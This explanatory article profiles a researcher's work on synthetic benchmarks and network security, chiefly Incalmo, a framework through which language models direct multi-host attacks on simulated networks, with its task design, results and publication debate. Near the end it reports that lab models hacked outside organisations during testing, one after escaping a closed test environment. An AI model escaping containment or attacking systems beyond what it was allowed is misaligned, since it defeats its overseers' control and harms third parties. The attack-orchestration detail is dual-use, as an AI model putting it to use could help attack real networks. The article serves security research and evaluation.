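AgentFuel starts with a description or sample of a company's data. It uses a language model to help define the states that a sensor, server or shopper can be in, how long each state lasts, which states can follow it, and what measurements it produces. It then generates records, inserts incidents such as a sudden spike, and writes questions about them with known answers. The incidents are needed because an agent that always reports no spike would get a perfect score on data without one. When AgentFuel works from a description alone, it has no private records to leak.

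The team tested six agents on synthetic e-commerce, sensor and telecoms data. The agents reached 73% accuracy on simple questions but about 10% on questions about sequences and incidents. The paper also lists results for six sample questions put to four of the agents, including Databricks Genie and Snowflake Cortex Analyst, and only one of the 24 was correct.

The wording of some questions may partly explain the results. One asks for the average time between viewing a product and adding it to the cart, which is ambiguous if a shopper views the product several times. Rockfish also has a commercial interest in showing that existing tests are inadequate. It has published its benchmarks, so others can check them, but the software that generates the data is proprietary. In a preliminary experiment, the team used AgentFuel's tests to improve an agent automatically and raised its accuracy by 17%.

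Sekar's other 2026 paper on time series, *AHA*, is about the cost of analysing old data. Companies that collect huge numbers of measurements often have to choose between paying heavily for exact answers about the past and accepting approximate ones. *AHA* presents a system that avoids this choice by exploiting regularities in the data and in the questions analysts ask. Sekar and his co-authors report that it cuts the total cost by a factor of 34 to 85 with no loss of accuracy. In the important applications where they deployed it, it cut the cost by a factor of about four. Conviva supported the work with funds and computing resources.

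## How he came to study LLM agents that attack networks

While working on synthetic data, Sekar also studied how to tell which attacks on a network are realistic. He co-directs the Future of Enterprise Security initiative at CyLab. His regular co-authors on network attacks include Lujo Bauer, also of Carnegie Mellon, and the doctoral student Brian Singer. They published a study of threats to the power grid in 2023 and two systems for attacking simulated networks in 2025: Perry, which tests decoys, and Incalmo, which lets language models direct the attack.

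### Disagreements about the power grid

Grid operators, academics and policymakers disagree about which cyberattacks on the power grid are likely and how much damage they would do. They disagree, for example, about the MadIoT attack, in which an intruder hijacks many power-hungry household devices, such as air conditioners, and switches them on together to unbalance the grid. *Shedding Light on Inconsistencies in Grid Cybersecurity* (Singer, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 18 grid experts and found similar disagreements about several other well-studied threats. The survey shows that experts disagree, but its sample is too small to show how many hold each view.

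Sekar blames ad hoc simulations and errors in datasets, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Two teams that model the same attack with different assumptions about the grid can reach opposite conclusions. In *Securing the Grid*, Bauer, Pileggi and Sekar call for rigorous, standardised modelling. They have also asked for better public datasets and for threat models that match what attackers can realistically do.

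### Perry: testing decoys on a simulated network

Companies have a similar problem when they want to know whether a defence would work. One defence is deception, which means planting fake machines, passwords or files. An intruder who touches one wastes time and may reveal the intrusion. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) presented software for testing such decoys against simulated attackers.

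Perry is built around an abstraction layer, software that turns a planner's high-level instructions into detailed operations. A user might describe a defender that deploys ten decoys, waits until a machine contacts one, and then restores that machine from a clean copy. The user describes the attacker in the same way. Perry works out the detailed operations for each network, so the same attacker and defender can run on a different network without changes.

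In the team's main example, the defender took 44 lines of code with Perry and 467 without it, and the attacker took 94 lines instead of 1,596. The team produced the longer versions by mechanically translating the Perry programs, so a skilled programmer might have written shorter ones.

The team ran 55 combinations of attacker, defence and network. Decoys that only sat on the network usually delayed attackers without stopping them, while defences that also restored compromised machines could stop many attackers. The results depended heavily on the attacker. One set of decoys slowed an imitation of the 2017 Equifax intruders by 49%, but an attacker who already knew the network's layout by only about 2.5%.

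Singer and colleagues also tried an LLM attacker that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of 30 trials with them, ten for each of three defences. This is weak evidence that decoys help, because if they made no difference, both successes would still fall among the ten undefended trials about 6% of the time. A clearer sign that decoys affected the attacker is that it used 88% to 92% of its commands on them.

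The Perry and Incalmo papers both cite the grid study as a source for a test network modelled on the Colonial Pipeline intrusion. They don't cite each other, but they share several test networks and have components with the same names and functions, which suggests that they grew out of the same work. The first version of Incalmo appeared in early 2025 and Perry in June, so the dates don't show that Perry led to Incalmo. Either project may also owe something to the enterprise security initiative, or to Sekar's thesis argument for managing a network as one system, but this too is an inference.

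### The first tests of Incalmo

Singer led the work on Incalmo, with Sekar and Bauer as faculty advisers and Keane Lucas of Anthropic among the co-authors. They said they were motivated by a gap in existing tests, which mostly gave language models security puzzles or a single machine to break into. Real intruders often pass through several machines to reach their target. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (Singer, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can also carry out these multi-host attacks, which the early version of the paper calls "multistage".

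The team built ten networks of 25 to 50 virtual machines, with real software and known security flaws. One reproduces the network at Equifax, the credit-reporting company from which intruders stole the records of an estimated 143 million Americans. The replica has 48 databases for the attacker to find and copy.

To measure partial progress, the team described each network as an attack graph,

G = (S, A, S₀, S_g).

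S is the set of states an attacker can reach, such as control of a particular server. A is the set of actions that lead from one state to another. S₀ contains the starting states, and S_g contains the goals. An attack succeeds completely if its path includes every state in S_g. The Equifax graph has 246 states, and 48 of them are goals, one for each database.

In the early tests, three models issued commands without Incalmo from a machine that already had the necessary tools. None completed an attack on any network, and they reached 1% to 30% of the states. The best result came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stole one of 25 files in one trial. PentestGPT, an existing system that advises a human operator, did not get any files.

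Anthropic reported that with Incalmo, models completely compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised another four. All six models it tested had at least partial success on the Equifax network.

### How Incalmo divides the work

In the November 2025 version, Singer and colleagues examined more closely why models fail when they have to write every command themselves. On two of the networks, 47% to 90% of the attempted steps were irrelevant, such as attacks on services with no exploitable flaw. Models also got 6% to 41% of the steps wrong. Long outputs filled their context windows, making it harder to keep track of a plan. One command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

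Incalmo therefore gives the model a smaller job. The model decides what to do next and expresses it as one or more of five tasks:

- scan a network;
- move to another machine;
- gain higher privileges on a machine;
- search a machine for useful information;
- copy data out of the network.

A separate "task agent" then carries out each task. Most task agents are conventional programs, not LLM agents, and follow established practice among security professionals. Each one reports its result, and the model chooses the next task.

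Three services support the model and the task agents. The first is a database of everything the attack has discovered, so the model can look up details instead of remembering them. The second uses that database to find which machines the attacker could reach next. The third keeps control of the machines Incalmo has taken over and passes instructions to them.

In one run on the Equifax network, Claude Sonnet 4 first had Incalmo take over a web server. The model recognized that this server was a dead end and chose the other one, where a task agent found passwords for the databases. The model didn't have to write the code for breaking in or work out a route for the stolen data.

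### The November 2025 results

The later version presents Incalmo as a tool for red teams, the people or software that companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses. It tests Incalmo on 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. The team designed ten by hand and generated the other 30 with software. The main comparison is with ExpertPromptShell, the best rival system, in which the model both plans the attack and writes the commands. Both systems used Sonnet 4 and had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network.

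Singer and colleagues count a network as a success if the system captured at least one important target, such as a database, in at least one of the five trials. That is a low bar, though they also report stricter measures:

| Result, out of 40 networks | Incalmo | ExpertPromptShell |
|---|---|---|
| At least one target in at least one trial | 37 | 3 |
| At least one target in every trial | 28 | 0 |
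| At least half of the targets, all trials combined | 21 | 0 |
| Every target, all trials combined | 9 | 0 |

The last two rows combine the targets captured in different trials, so a network can count as fully captured even if no single attack captured every target. The team argues that the low bar for success matches how companies judge red teams today, since one stolen database is a serious finding. But a company that wants a list of its weaknesses needs a thorough test, and Incalmo managed that on fewer than a quarter of the networks.

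Sometimes the model captured one target and stopped, even though it could have queried Incalmo for more routes. The three complete failures were on networks where the attacker had to scan from outside and then again from inside. The models apparently did not account for the fact that the same scan can give different results when run from different places.

Incalmo was quick and cheap when it worked. It gained full control of all 15 target machines on one network in 12 to 18 minutes and copied all 48 Equifax databases in 54 minutes. The slowest complete capture took 70 minutes, and the most expensive run cost about $15.

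### How much of the success belongs to the model?

These results show that a language model can direct a multi-host attack if it has the right software. They are weaker evidence of the model's own hacking ability, because people wrote the programs that do the technical work. Anthropic acknowledged that some of Incalmo's tools were built with these test networks in mind, and that an attacker would need to add more tools to threaten real networks.

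Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered. When they replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 detailed ones, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks, even though the models could still use the database and the route-finding service. When they kept the high-level tasks but took away the model's access to those two services, it succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

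They also replaced the five conventional task agents with LLM agents, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for everything. The system failed on all three networks they tried when they replaced all five, but it could still succeed when they replaced only one, depending on which one. Each LLM agent had at most ten interactions to finish a task, so a higher limit might have produced better results.

The team concludes that Incalmo's abstraction layer matters more than the size of the model. With Incalmo, all ten models succeeded on between six and nine of the ten networks. With it, small models captured every target on five networks, while larger models without it did so on none.

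Perry gives indirect evidence of how much the language model adds. One of its attackers is a fixed program that uses no language model and explores each newly found machine before going back to older ones. Without decoys, it achieved all its goals on four of five networks, including the Equifax one, and 66% of its goals on the fifth. Some of these networks closely resemble Incalmo's, and the program used much the same high-level actions. For networks like these, a simple rule for choosing the next target may be enough once someone has written the tools. A language model could still be more useful on networks where the program gets stuck. Giving the fixed program Incalmo's task agents and running it on all 40 networks would test this directly.

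### Networks that nobody defends

No one monitored the test networks or tried to expel the intruder. The software that generated 30 of them checked that there was a working route to every target, which a well-maintained network might not have. Incalmo used only known flaws. The tests therefore show what can happen on a network with unpatched flaws when nobody responds to the attack. That situation is plausible, since the Equifax intruders got in through a known flaw that the company had not fixed.

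The trials do not show whether Incalmo would go unnoticed, and some of its behaviour would probably have attracted attention. In one trial, a small model infected all 15 of a network's external web servers, then infected them all again.

In the Perry experiments, decoys combined with detailed monitoring reduced the share of goals that the fixed program achieved on the Equifax network from 100% to 3%. On the Colonial Pipeline network, where the aim was to reach machines that control physical equipment, the same defence reduced the share only to 60%. But the LLM attacker in Perry wrote its own commands, so these experiments don't show how well Incalmo would do against decoys.

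Singer and colleagues call their study a first step and propose adding defenders and ways for Incalmo to evade them. They respond to concerns about realism by saying that they had to rely on public reports and earlier research because companies keep the details of their networks secret.

### The decision to publish

Incalmo could help criminals as well as companies, but the team decided to release its code. Singer and colleagues argue that security researchers have long published tools with both uses, and that such tools often help defenders more than attackers. Professional red teams are expensive, so cheaper tests would let companies check their networks more often. Before publishing, the team warned the makers of the language models so that they could add safeguards.

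One further reassurance in the early version of the paper is that Incalmo had only five exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). This is less persuasive for the later version of Incalmo, which can optionally use Metasploit, a large public collection of exploits. The later paper relies more on the argument that Incalmo poses risks similar to those of existing attack tools. That is true of the individual exploits, but the paper also presents Incalmo as a significant advance in combining them without an expert, and that advance could help an unskilled attacker.

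### What newer models can do without Incalmo

Anthropic later worked with Carnegie Mellon to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated networks. The model consistently did better than Sonnet 4, CyberScoop reported, but Anthropic still saw "a critical gap" in its ability to carry out whole attacks mostly on its own.

The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a further Anthropic evaluation in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of the networks without the custom toolkit that earlier models had needed. On the Equifax network, it stole all of the simulated personal data with standard, freely available tools. It identified the flaw in the network's software at once and wrote working code to exploit it. In the November paper, Sonnet 4 had tried and failed to write working code for a flaw in the same software. The newer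 model could now do some of the expert work that Incalmo's programs used to do. Schneier wrote that models were improving at this faster than he had expected, and predicted "a major power shift in cybersecurity".

By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during testing (ABC News, *'A concern to all'*, 2026). OpenAI's had first escaped from a closed test environment. The 2025 finding that unaided models could not complete an attack therefore does not show what current models can do.

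### Sekar's views on AI risk

Singer gave most of the interviews about Incalmo, so the press coverage is a poor guide to what Sekar thinks. Sekar discussed AI risk in a September 2026 interview for CBS News' Pittsburgh station, *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"*. CBS refers only to a Carnegie Mellon professor who specialises in AI security, but the university lists the interview among Sekar's media appearances.

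The leaders of several AI companies had recently called for a global slowdown in AI development because they feared the technology could destroy humanity. In its headline, the station quotes Sekar as saying that the risk of AI "going rogue is very real", then paraphrases him as saying that dire warnings are misplaced. Its written summary does not give his reasons. He may think that extinction is unlikely, or that the warnings draw attention away from more immediate dangers. It is also unclear from the headline whether he supports a slowdown.
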